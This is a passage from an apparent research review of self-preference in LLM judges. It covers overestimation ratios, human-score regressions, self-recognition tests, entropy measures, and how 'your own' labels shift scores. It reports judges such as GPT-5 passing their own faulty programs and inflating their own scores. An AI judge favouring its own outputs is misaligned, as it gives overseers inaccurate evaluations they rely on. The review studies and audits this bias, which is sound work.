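The paper's results for individual task types are unreliable. Two of its tables contradict each other. For example, Gemma 3 27B's bias on text generation is −0.12 in one and +0.117 in the other. Both tables are also inconsistent with Qwen3-235B-Thinking's overall bias of 0.124, because they show a bias of at least 0.336 on each of the three main task types, which make up 86% of the prompts. Even with the lower set of figures, the remaining 14% would need to average about −1.7 to produce the overall value, but the lowest possible score is −1.

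### Failures that judges overlook

A stricter control is to look only at outputs that failed a test. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studies judges that mark an output against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. It uses 12 models as both judges and generators.

Two of their benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the researchers used 177 problems with 5,685 hidden tests, and the judge had to say whether a program would pass each test. The overestimation rate is the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as passed. The measure of self-preference is a ratio:

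ratio = overestimation rate for the judge's own outputs / average rate for unrelated models' outputs

The ratio divides the rate at which a judge passes its own failed outputs by its average rate for unrelated models, so a judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of these as passed, a rate of 38.0%. Its average rate for unrelated models was 1.88%, so its ratio is 20.2. Eight of the 12 judges had ratios reliably above 1 on this benchmark, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.78. On IFEval, 11 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

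The ratio of 20 partly reflects GPT-5's ability, because faults in its programs are often subtle, while a weak model's are easier to see. The ratio fell to 6.2 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is closer to GPT-5 in ability. On the 209 tests that both models failed, it was 5.5 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 12.8). Pombal and colleagues also grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest.

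These checks don't rule out repeated errors. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so GPT-5 may accept its own program only because it repeats the mistake it made when writing the program. The smaller ratios on IFEval fit this explanation, since a judge can check a response for commas without solving a hard problem. But GPT-5 failed only 32 IFEval instructions, too few for a precise estimate.

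The confidence intervals for LiveCodeBench are probably too narrow. They treat every test as independent, but one faulty program can fail many tests for the same reason.

The ratio is also hard to compare between judges because its maximum depends on how often each judge passes other models' failures. Gemma 3 4B marked 98.6% of its own failed IFEval instructions as passed, and 95.8% of other models' failures, so its ratio was 1.03 and couldn't have exceeded 1.04. GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench could become very large because its rate for other models was low.

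### Medical answers and score shifts

The third benchmark, HealthBench, tests medical conversations against 48,562 human-written criteria, some of which are subjective. Five large models supplied the reference verdicts by majority vote. GPT-5 overlooked 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of other models', a ratio of 1.54. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.71, meaning it overlooked a smaller share of its own failures than of other models'. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge only with models of similar quality, most ratios were close to 1, but GPT-5's was still 1.38.

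The majority vote could hide some bias because it includes models from the judges' own families. Without GPT models in the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and the ratio for gpt-oss-120B, a smaller OpenAI model, rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

The researchers also calculated how much each judge raised or lowered a model's total score, after subtracting the judge's average leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, while no other judge gave GPT-5 more than 1.9 extra points. That is enough to change the order of closely matched models.

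The score shift can exaggerate bias in weak models because they have more failures that can be wrongly passed. Llama 4 Scout gave itself 2.6 extra points even though its ratio was 0.80, meaning that it wrongly passed a smaller share of its own failures than of other models' failures. It failed 25,364 criteria and wrongly passed itself on 6,330 of them, while unrelated models averaged about 5,500 false passes each. The same effect may also account for part of the 10.9 extra points that Gemma 3 4B gave itself.

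### Human scores as the reference

*Play Favorites*, by Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services, uses human ratings to control for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators and the nine models rated the answers on up to six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to a source. The researchers then fitted a regression:

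judge's score = constants + β · human score + γ · own + λ · family

The constants account for differences in strictness between judges and for differences between the six qualities. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote it. So γ measures self-preference and λ measures family preference. In a simulated example from the paper, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. An answer with a human score of 0.5 then gets 0.40 from the judge if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

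GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human scores justified, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured models from their own families. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially for faithfulness. The effects were small, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe them as comparable to a score difference of 0.02. Since most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, a difference of that size could still reverse the ranking of two good models.

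Noise in the human ratings can produce a bias of this size. Suppose a fair judge writes answers whose true quality is 0.04 higher than the others', and half of the variation in human scores is noise. The regression will estimate β at about 0.5 instead of 1. It will then predict that the judge scores its own answers only 0.02 higher, and count the other 0.02 as self-preference. For a judge that writes worse answers, the same error produces negative self-preference, as in Llama 3 8B.

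The annotators' ratings were fairly noisy. All three agreed 81% of the time, but most answers received high scores, which makes agreement by chance likely. Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance, was only 0.28. The researchers acknowledge that errors in human scores can inflate their estimates, but they found similar results when they repeated the analysis with models from other families as the reference. Controlling for length changed almost nothing. Removing the two weakest models slightly reduced the estimates, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant.

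### Tests of developers' current systems

Developers have also begun to test for self-preference. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, includes a "Claude self-preference evaluation". According to *Section 4b*, a summary of this part of the card, the test measures whether a model rates a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. The effect was larger in Claude Haiku 4.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

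Changing only the stated author keeps quality, length and wording the same, but this test would not detect a judge that favours Claude's style whatever name is given. Also, 0.2 points out of 10 is about the same proportion of the scale as the 0.02 that could reorder models in *Play Favorites*.

Another way to check for bias is to use a judge from a different developer. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports results from a GPT-5 grader for the company's test of political even-handedness. Claude graded some pairs of answers as less even-handed than GPT-5 did, possibly because it gave more weight to whether the answers matched in substance and presentation. This difference alone doesn't show which grader is right.

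*The Quiet Bundling* reports an independent test of two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, in their developers' coding tools. Neither rated its own company's code more favourably. The code review was one of three studies with about 3,600 decisions in total, so it could have missed a small bias. The result also doesn't contradict GPT-5's leniency on LiveCodeBench, which concerned only faulty programs that GPT-5 had written itself.

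### The measures compared

| Measure | What it holds fixed | What can still distort it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate (Chen and colleagues) | The judge's answer is wrong and the other is right | Guessing; how convincing the right answer is | 86% for Qwen 2.5 72B on MATH500 |
| DBG score (*Beyond the Surface*) | Average quality according to outside judges | Guessing by weak judges; wrong gold labels | 41.7 points for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 2.1 for 14B |
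| Proxy surplus (Roytburg and colleagues) | The question, the opponent and the outcome | Losing answers that are not equally bad | Averages of 2.0 to 6.9 points on three tasks |
| Family lift (Awuni and colleagues) | The answers, which several judges compare | Related judges may notice real strengths | 6.7 points |
| Matched pairs (Yang and colleagues) | Scores from two outside judges | Errors in those scores; style; position bias | −0.229 to +0.307 |
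| Overestimation ratio (Pombal and colleagues) | The output fails the criterion | Subtle failures; repeated errors | 0.83 to 20.2 on LiveCodeBench, 0.71 to 1.54 on HealthBench |
| Regression (Spiliopoulou and colleagues) | The human score | Noise in human scores | Up to about 0.02 where most scores are 0.90 to 1 |
| Stated author (*Section 4b*) | The whole text | Misses preferences that don't depend on the label | Under 0.2 of 10 points for Mythos Preview |

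The same judge can get opposite results under different measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured itself in general conversation but was lenient with its own faulty programs. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of −0.151 in the matched pairs and a surplus of 23.3 points in the proxy test on MMLU. Both models looked biased on questions where they had made an error they might repeat. These results don't support a single bias figure for recent judges, or even for one judge across all tasks. They do suggest that some judges are still biased. The evidence is strongest for GPT-5, which favoured itself on HealthBench even against models of similar quality.

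### Minimum controls for an audit

Each of these measures has a weakness that another can cover. A credible audit of a judge would need at least these controls:

- The audit uses the tasks, prompt and scoring format that the judge will have in practice, because results from one task don't carry over to another.
- Several unrelated judges assess the same outputs. Without them, a difference in quality can look like bias.
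- The gold labels come from automatic tests where possible, and otherwise from people or models outside the judge's family. The report states how often the labels are wrong.
- The judge also assesses other models' outputs with the same outcome and, where possible, the same error. This separates self-preference from guessing and repeated mistakes.
- In pairwise tests, the judge sees both orders, and the report gives the share of consistent verdicts. A judge that is rarely consistent gets no score for fairness.
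- The main test hides the authors' names, and a separate test changes them.
- The results include raw counts and differences in percentage points as well as ratios. Confidence intervals treat all outputs for one prompt as a single group.

### An experiment to measure the remainder

The proxy test and the comparison between judges could be combined in one experiment. Let a be a wrong answer by judge A, b a wrong answer with the same mistake by another model, and r a right answer by a third model. Let s_A(a, r) be the probability that judge A gives to a when it compares a with r, averaged over both orders. Let s_C be the average for unrelated judges C that are about as accurate as A and wrote none of these answers. Then:

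remainder = [s_A(a, r) − s_A(b, r)] − [s_C(a, r) − s_C(b, r)]

The first bracket is the proxy surplus, and the second is how much more convincing the other judges find a than b. For Qwen 2.5 72B on MATH500, the proxy surplus was 20 points. If unrelated judges gave Qwen's wrong answers 45% and the other models' wrong answers 33%, 12 of the 20 points would reflect a real difference in how convincing the answers are, and the other 8 would be specific to Qwen.

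The experiment would need far more data than existing studies have for strong judges. Reducing the margin of error on Qwen's surplus from about 10 points to 1 would take about 2,000 wrong answers instead of 20, and subtracting the second bracket would add noise. To collect that many errors from a strong model, researchers would have to use harder questions and sample several answers to each.

Adding another judge from A's own family would show how much of the remaining bias is family preference. Repeating the comparisons with the correct solution in the prompt would show how much of it depends on A not knowing the right answer.

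## Whether models can recognise their own text, and whether believed authorship changes scores

These estimates of the remaining bias do not identify its cause. If recognition is the cause, judges must identify their own text and score it higher as a result. Researchers have mostly tested these two claims separately, and the evidence that believed authorship changes scores is much stronger than the evidence that judges recognise their own text.

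### Ten models and a list of candidates

The 2024 paper *Self-Recognition in Language Models* found no general ability to recognise their own text in the models it tested. When asked to pick out their own answer from several, the models tended to choose the one they judged best.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, reached a similarly negative conclusion with newer models. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each wrote 200 texts, half of them about 100 words long and half about 500. The 20 prompts asked for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then assessed the texts of all ten in two tasks. In one it chose the author from a list of the ten models, and in the other it classified the text as its own or not.

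The models chose the correct author 10.3% of the time for one text length and 10.9% for the other, while guessing would give 10%. (The paper's introduction and its results section assign these figures to opposite lengths.) GPT and Claude models wrote 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the attributions for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. Only five models named themselves on short texts, and four on long ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right about all of its own texts without distinguishing them from the rest.

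For this task, a model must both recognise its own text and connect it to its own name. The models could generally name the family they belonged to, but not always their exact version. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" on the grounds that OpenAI had not released it yet. In their reasoning, the models associated high-quality text with GPT and Claude, so reputation may have guided many of their choices.

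The yes-or-no task avoids names, but its results are harder to interpret. A model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, because it wrote only a tenth of the texts. The models averaged 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones, and Bai and colleagues treat scores below 90% as failure. By that standard, a model that claimed 80% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's would fail with a score of 80%, even though it has some ability to recognise its own writing.

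The F1 score is more informative. It combines precision, the share of a model's claims that are correct, with recall, the share of its own texts that it claims:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The invented model has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31, which gives an F1 score of 0.44. A model that claims every text as its own gets 0.18. All ten real models scored below 0.30, so none of them recognised their own text as well as the invented model does.

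A model that can sometimes recognise its own text can still score low if it is unwilling to claim anything. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never answered "yes". In one case GPT-5 reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". By contrast, GLM claimed nearly half of all texts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed most of the long ones. The answers therefore depend heavily on how readily a model says "yes", regardless of what it can detect.

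### Claims about one text and about two

Asking a model which of two texts it wrote removes the problem of reluctance, because it has to claim one. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) confirms Panickssery and colleagues' finding that models do better in this format than with a single text. The format can also overstate recognition, because a model may pick the text it rates higher.

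One positive result they describe comes from a study by Ackerman and Panickssery (2025). Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, could recognise its own text on several kinds of task, while the raw model did poorly, especially when it saw only one text. The study also found a direction in the chat model's internal state that controls its claims of authorship. The internal state is a long list of numbers that the model computes at each token, and a direction is a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers. Adding the pattern made the model claim to have written a text, and subtracting it made the model deny this.

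This worked regardless of who had written the text, so the direction controls the model's answers about authorship without making them more accurate. Researchers can therefore manipulate an internal cause of these answers, but the result does not show that this cause is normally active when the model grades a text, or that activating it would change a grade.

### Information that does not reach the answer

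Zhou and colleagues looked inside models for recognition of their own text that the models fail to show when asked directly. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8B DeepSeek model. When shown one text and asked whether they had written it, the models had average accuracies of 39.4%, 48.7% and 48.8% respectively, no better than guessing.

Qwen's internal states contained more information about authorship than its answers did. Zhou and colleagues gave the model 400 of its own texts, 400 by people and 400 by ChatGPT, and its internal states for the three sources formed largely separate clusters. When the prompt asked about authorship, Qwen's own texts became easier to separate from the rest, while human and ChatGPT texts became harder to tell apart. The researchers conclude that the model distinguishes "self" from "other" internally but fails to express the distinction.

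The way a model produces a one-word answer shows how this can happen. Let h be the final internal state, and let w_yes and w_no be the weights that turn it into scores for the two answers. Then:

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = (w_yes − w_no) · h + constant

The model's answer depends only on the part of h that these weights use. Suppose h contains two numbers. The first is 1 for the model's own texts and −1 for others, and the second is the model's general inclination to say "yes". If the weights use only the second number, the model gives the same answer for every author, even though a separate program that reads the first number would identify the model's own texts every time.

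Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to the conversion of the internal state into probabilities for the whole vocabulary. That explanation is probably too broad. The vocabulary is far larger than the state, so the full set of probabilities usually preserves most of the information. The test then loses most of it by using only two of those probabilities.

One of their results also suggests that some information does reach the answer. Qwen was right only 32.9% of the time when the other texts came from ChatGPT. If the two sources supplied equal numbers of texts, the gap between Qwen's claims follows from its accuracy:

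share of own texts claimed − share of others' texts claimed = 2 × accuracy − 1 = −0.34

Qwen therefore claimed ChatGPT's texts 34 percentage points more often than its own. A model that could not tell the two sets of texts apart would claim both equally often. Qwen may have claimed the texts it judged to be better, but the experiment did not test this.

The researchers' remedy, cognitive surgery, raised the average accuracy of the three models to between 66.2% and 88.0%. It uses texts of known authorship to learn which internal states go with each source. A classifier then decides who wrote a new text, and the method edits the model's final state so that the model gives the classifier's answer. The higher accuracy shows how well a classifier can read the states, but not that the model can use the same information itself. The states also separated human from ChatGPT writing, so separation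 alone isn't evidence that a model responds specially to its own text.

### Lower uncertainty on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a more specific trace of a model's own writing. They measured the entropy H of a model's predictions as it reads, which is its uncertainty over every possible next token. Roytburg and colleagues applied the same measure to judges' votes. The results are in nats, which use natural logarithms, so an even split between two tokens gives 0.69 instead of the 1 it would give in bits. Entropy can differ from perplexity, which depends on the token that actually follows.

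Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to 20 prompts by itself and four other chat models. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared as the assistant's turn in a conversation, as the user's turn or as plain text. To check whether Llama's answers were just easier to continue, the researchers repeated the test with all five models as readers. Each had its lowest entropy on its own text. The base version of Llama did not show this pattern when it read the same answers.

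The effect also grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion, so the small open judges in many self-preference studies may have had little of this ability. In OLMo-3 32B, the effect first appeared during training on example answers, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Later training on preferences between answers extended it to the other formats, and training on tasks with checkable results made it larger.

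Lower entropy on a model's own text, which G. and Lindsey describe as implicit recognition, fits the familiarity account at least as well. They found that the model internally represents how surprising the latest token was, and that changing this representation changes the entropy of the next prediction. Few tokens in a model's own text are surprising to it, so its predictions become more confident. This process doesn't require the model to represent who wrote the text. The experiments don't test whether lower entropy leads to higher scores.

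### The assistant as a point of reference

A second paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), connects this measure to a model's answers about authorship. G. asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written each of a set of one-sentence news summaries, about 30 from each source. The model gave the answer "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human-written ones.

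These figures show much better recognition than Bai and colleagues found, but the result depends on the comparison texts. Llama claimed summaries by its raw version, and others it had not generated, about as readily as its own. G. suggests that Llama accepts as its own anything it could have produced. A judge that did this would favour text in its own general style even if another model wrote it, which would look like a preference for models in its own family.

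The model also denied writing famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, although it could predict them with very little uncertainty (low entropy). Low entropy is therefore not enough to make a model claim it wrote a text. This is evidence against the simplest version of the familiarity account of authorship claims, although that version may still explain scores.

G. then had the model write 30 summaries in each of 22 roles, such as librarian, pirate and dragon. The model judged all of these summaries in the same roles and as the ordinary assistant. As the assistant, its average probability of claiming a summary as its own was 89% for the librarian's summaries but only 5% for the pirate's. This probability tended to be lower for roles in which the model's internal states were further from those it had as the assistant (a correlation of −0.88).

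For roles with a distinctive voice, the best predictor of a claim was a comparison with the assistant:

advantage = H_assistant(text) − H_role(text)

Suppose the assistant's average entropy on a text is 1.6 nats and the pirate's is 0.9. The advantage is 0.7, so the pirate is likely to claim to have written it. If the assistant's average on a plain summary is 0.6 and the pirate's is 0.8, the advantage is −0.2 and the pirate is likely to deny writing it. G. interprets this as a test of whether the current role or the assistant wrote the text. He also tried each of 22 other roles in place of the assistant in the formula, and none worked as well overall for the distinctive roles.

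The evidence is correlational and comes from a single model. A rule that chose between predictors based on a role's distance from the assistant was then tested on roles left out of its fitting, where its predictions correlated only moderately (0.47) with the model's actual claims of authorship. But if the interpretation is right, self-recognition depends on the role in the prompt as well as on the model. A judge told to act as a strict examiner might claim different texts as its own than it would with no role.

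### Human text and interrupted answers

Several positive results depend on using human text as the alternative, which makes the test easier. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test and covers 18 models released between March 2024 and August 2025. Each model continues a short passage, and its continuation is paired with the original human one. The model then sees both, labelled "Entity 1" and "Entity 2", and either says which entity it is or matches two new texts to the entities. Chance accuracy is 50%.

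Average scores on most of the benchmark's tasks were 22% to 46% of the way from chance to perfect, which would correspond to 61% to 73% on the self-recognition task. Three people tried the human version and all scored 100%, and Li and colleagues used that score for all human participants in later comparisons. Neither format isolates self-recognition, because a model can identify its own text by recognising that one passage looks machine-written, and it can match new texts to the labelled examples without knowing which entity it is.

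Within a conversation, a model may also detect that it did not write part of its own answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's answer. On the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When he repeated the test and added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's state before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently checked the word against what it had been preparing to say.

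Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. They would also be of little use to a typical judge, which receives a finished answer in a new prompt and has no access to the internal states that produced it. G. and Lindsey found that models can report inserted text through a different mechanism from the one that lowers their entropy, and that the reporting mechanism operates only when the question requires it. If explicit recognition of finished texts works in the same way, a judge asked only about quality might never check who wrote them.

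### Judging without a writing style

The recognition experiments do not show how a judge would behave if it believed that a text was its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tests this using only texts that the judge did not write. Its ten judges include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is one of the most current studies of self-preference.

The researchers started with 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for a single story and repeated the task 30 times, which produced 300 selections in total. The judges compared choices made from the same sentences, because the models never wrote a story.

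A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing, by comparing it with the five most similar selections. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent, while Mistral Large 3's choices were only slightly more consistent than random ones.

In the blind test, ten judges each scored all 300 selections three times without knowing their source, for a total of 9,000 evaluations. They used a 1-to-7 scale for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best.

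To control for this, the researchers fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β_S · own + judge + selector + selection

As in the regression from *Play Favorites*, "own" marks the judge's own work, and the judge term accounts for some judges being stricter than others. The selector term accounts for some models making better selections, and the last term accounts for repeated scores of the same selection. So β_S measures the extra score a judge gives its own selections.

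With all ten judges, β_S was +0.181 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23). Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it was +0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06). These two judges put at least 81% of their scores on two neighbouring values for every quality, so they hardly distinguished between selections.

A judge that gives everything nearly the same score can appear biased in this regression. Suppose other judges rate Mistral's selections one point below average, while Mistral rates all selections equally. The regression predicts that Mistral will also rate its own work lower, so the missing point is counted as self-preference. A judge that guesses in pairwise tests creates a similar problem.

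Some judges may favour their own selections while others disfavour them, even though the average effect was +0.003. Yang and colleagues found this pattern with ordinary answers. In another version of the analysis, the researchers kept all ten judges and let the size of the self-preference effect differ between them. The effect had a standard deviation of 0.41 points across judges. Its average was still +0.181, but the confidence interval widened to −0.08 to 0.44, so the average was no longer significant.

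The researchers argue that the blind result is evidence against the familiarity account, because a judge's own pattern of choices should be the most familiar to it. But a familiar pattern of choices isn't the same as predictable wording. All the sentences came from the same pool, the prompt presented them in random order, and the study did not measure their perplexity. The blind test removed most of what the familiarity account relies on, along with the stylistic clues that would help a judge recognise its work, so it can't show whether familiarity or self-recognition matters for ordinary text.

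### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

In the second experiment, the researchers told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they paired one of its own selections with one by another model that it had scored almost equally in the blind test. The two selections' average scores differed by at most 0.25 points, and their scores for each quality by at most one point. This gave 40 pairs per judge.

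The judge then scored each selection separately, once with a prompt calling it "your own selection" and once with a prompt attributing it to "another language model". With three repetitions, this made 40 × 10 × 4 × 3 = 4,800 evaluations. Neither label named a model, so a famous name could not influence the score.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's | Difference |
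|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | 0.43 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.43 points, while the real source made almost no difference. The label's effect ranged across the four qualities from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how much the elements depended on one another. Excluding the two undiscriminating judges raised the average effect to 0.47.

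The next table compares each judge's scores in the two experiments. The blind gap is the judge's average score for its own selections minus its average for others, before any controls. The label columns show how far each label moved the judge's score from its blind score for the same selections.

| Judge | Blind gap | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" | Difference between labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
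| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.131 | −0.523 | 0.654 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.302 | −0.339 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.175 | −0.444 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.147 | −0.386 | 0.533 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.081 | −0.265 | 0.346 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.443 | +0.101 | 0.342 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.019 | −0.340 | 0.321 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.126 | −0.195 | 0.321 |
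| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.275 | −0.023 | 0.298 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.192 | −0.384 | 0.192 |

All ten judges gave higher scores under the label "your own selection", including Grok 4.3 and the smaller Qwen model, which had rated their own selections below others in the blind test. Six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably changed only the scores of work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only the scores of work labelled as another model's.

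On average across the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28, so about two thirds of the effect is a penalty for other models' work. This division is less certain than the total because the labelled prompts differed from the blind ones in more than the stated author. For example, the "own" prompt also said that the selector had chosen the sentences as the most useful for writing a story. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, which could be a reaction to this extra information.

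The labels may also have conveyed more than "self" and "other". "Another language model" identifies the selector as a machine, while "your own selection" doesn't do so explicitly. A general dislike of machine-made work could therefore explain part of the penalty. The phrase "your own selection" may also encourage a judge to stay consistent with a choice presented as its own. Adding the labels "a person's selection" and "a language model's selection" would help separate these explanations.

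### Research proposals

The researchers repeated the label experiment on longer texts. Each of the ten models wrote three research proposals on each of three topics, 90 in all. Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not serve as a judge, rewrote them in a uniform style. The ten models then scored the proposals from 1 to 10, first blind and then with the "own" and "other" labels. The labelled test used 85 pairs of proposals whose blind overall scores differed by at most half a point.

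| Quality | Effect of the "own" label | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.196 | below 0.001 |
| Novelty | +0.244 | 0.003 |
| Excitement | +0.206 | below 0.001 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.047 | 0.202 |
| Feasibility | −0.116 | 0.016 |

The real author again made no significant difference. The label shifted overall scores by about 2% of the possible range, compared with 7% for the story selections. Proposals may give a judge more evidence about quality, which would reduce the label's influence, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

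Feasibility scores moved in the opposite direction. Judges considered the same proposal less feasible when they believed it was their own, whereas simple favouritism would raise every score. Judges may treat novelty and feasibility as a trade-off, so a label that makes an idea seem more original also makes it seem harder to carry out. They might also be more critical of the practical details of their own plans. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that an audit based only on overall scores could miss part of a label's effect.

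### Names and reputations

Experiments with real model names are harder to interpret. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Saraf and colleagues (2025) had three commercial models judge AI-written blog posts with no author's name, the correct name or one of two false names. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, so Claude appeared to favour itself and Gemini to disfavour itself.

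Reputation alone could produce both results. If every judge added 0.3 points to anything labelled Claude and subtracted 0.3 from anything labelled Gemini, Claude would score its own label too high and Gemini would score its own too low, even though each treated its own label just as the other judges did. To detect self-preference, researchers would need to check whether Claude adds more to the Claude label than other judges do. The Claude name did raise scores across judges, which suggests that reputation is at least part of the cause.

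When attributing texts in Bai and colleagues' experiment, many models associated GPT and Claude with high quality before seeing any label, which suggests where such reputations might come from. The same problem affects the labels in Panickssery and colleagues' experiment.

Labels can also affect judgments when they don't name a model. According to the same account, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) found that judges ranked stated authors in the order expert, human, language model and unknown. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that judges paid closer attention to the author label than to the content. When judges prefer text labelled as their own, this may therefore be part of a broader tendency to use the stated source as a shortcut for judging quality.

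### From a stated author to an inferred one

The label experiments show that telling a judge it wrote a text can bias its judgement, but not that judges recognise their own text when the prompt names no author. For recognition to explain self-preference in blind tests, a judge would have to infer authorship from the text alone, without being asked.

The two experiments on story selections give a rough limit on how much this could have happened there. Assume that a partial belief changes the score in proportion to its strength. Then:

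blind preference = label effect × (belief for own work − belief for others' work)

"Belief" here means the average probability a judge gives to having made a selection itself. For the eight judges that distinguished between selections, the label effect was 0.47 points. If such a judge gave its own selections a probability of 0.60 and others' selections 0.40, its blind preference would be 0.47 × 0.20 = 0.09 points. The measured preference was 0.003 points, with an upper limit of 0.06. By this calculation, the average difference in belief was at most about 0.13 (0.06 / 0.47), although individual judges could have exceeded it.

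Judges may be better at recognising their own text in ordinary answers, which contain their own wording. Researchers could test this using the internal direction that Ackerman and Panickssery found. They could subtract it while a judge compares unlabelled answers, and check that the judge then denies having written its own. If its preference for those answers fell more than after an equally large change in a random direction, unprompted recognition would be a likely cause of the preference. If the preference stayed the same, the judge would be favouring something else about the text.

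## Whether models favour AI-written content over human-written content

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. AI-over-human preference is a model's tendency to choose AI-written content over comparable human-written content, whichever model wrote it. The two overlap when a judge compares its own text with a person's, as in Panickssery and colleagues' study of news summaries, where self-preference was strongest against human writers. To separate them, researchers must also have judges compare human text with text by other models.

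### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, adapted a method from research on discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical job applications under different names. Laurito and colleagues instead varied whether a person or a language model had written the description of an item, and never mentioned the author in the prompts.

The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each product, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, and each generator wrote a new description from the title and that list. For each paper, the generator read the full text without the abstract and wrote a new abstract of about the same length. For each film, the generator wrote a summary from only the title and year. The human version was Wikipedia's plot summary, so the two could differ in content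 as well as style.

Five models both generated texts and judged them: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The judge had to recommend a product, pick a paper for a literature review or recommend a film to buy. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices without knowing who had written the texts. The AI texts they saw came only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

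| Item | Generator | Models choosing the AI version | People choosing the AI version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 points |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 points |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 point |

Laurito and colleagues define bias as how much more often models choose AI text than people do. By this measure, the bias is large for products, smaller for papers, and absent for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries.

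Every judge saw each pair in both orders, but some had a strong position bias. Llama picked the first option in 73% of product choices, and GPT-4 did so in 73% of film choices. Because both orders are included, this bias pulls the results towards 50%, so it makes a preference for AI text look smaller instead of creating one. For example, if position decides 40% of pairs and the judge picks the AI version in 80% of the rest, the measured rate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68.

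### A preference that the judges share

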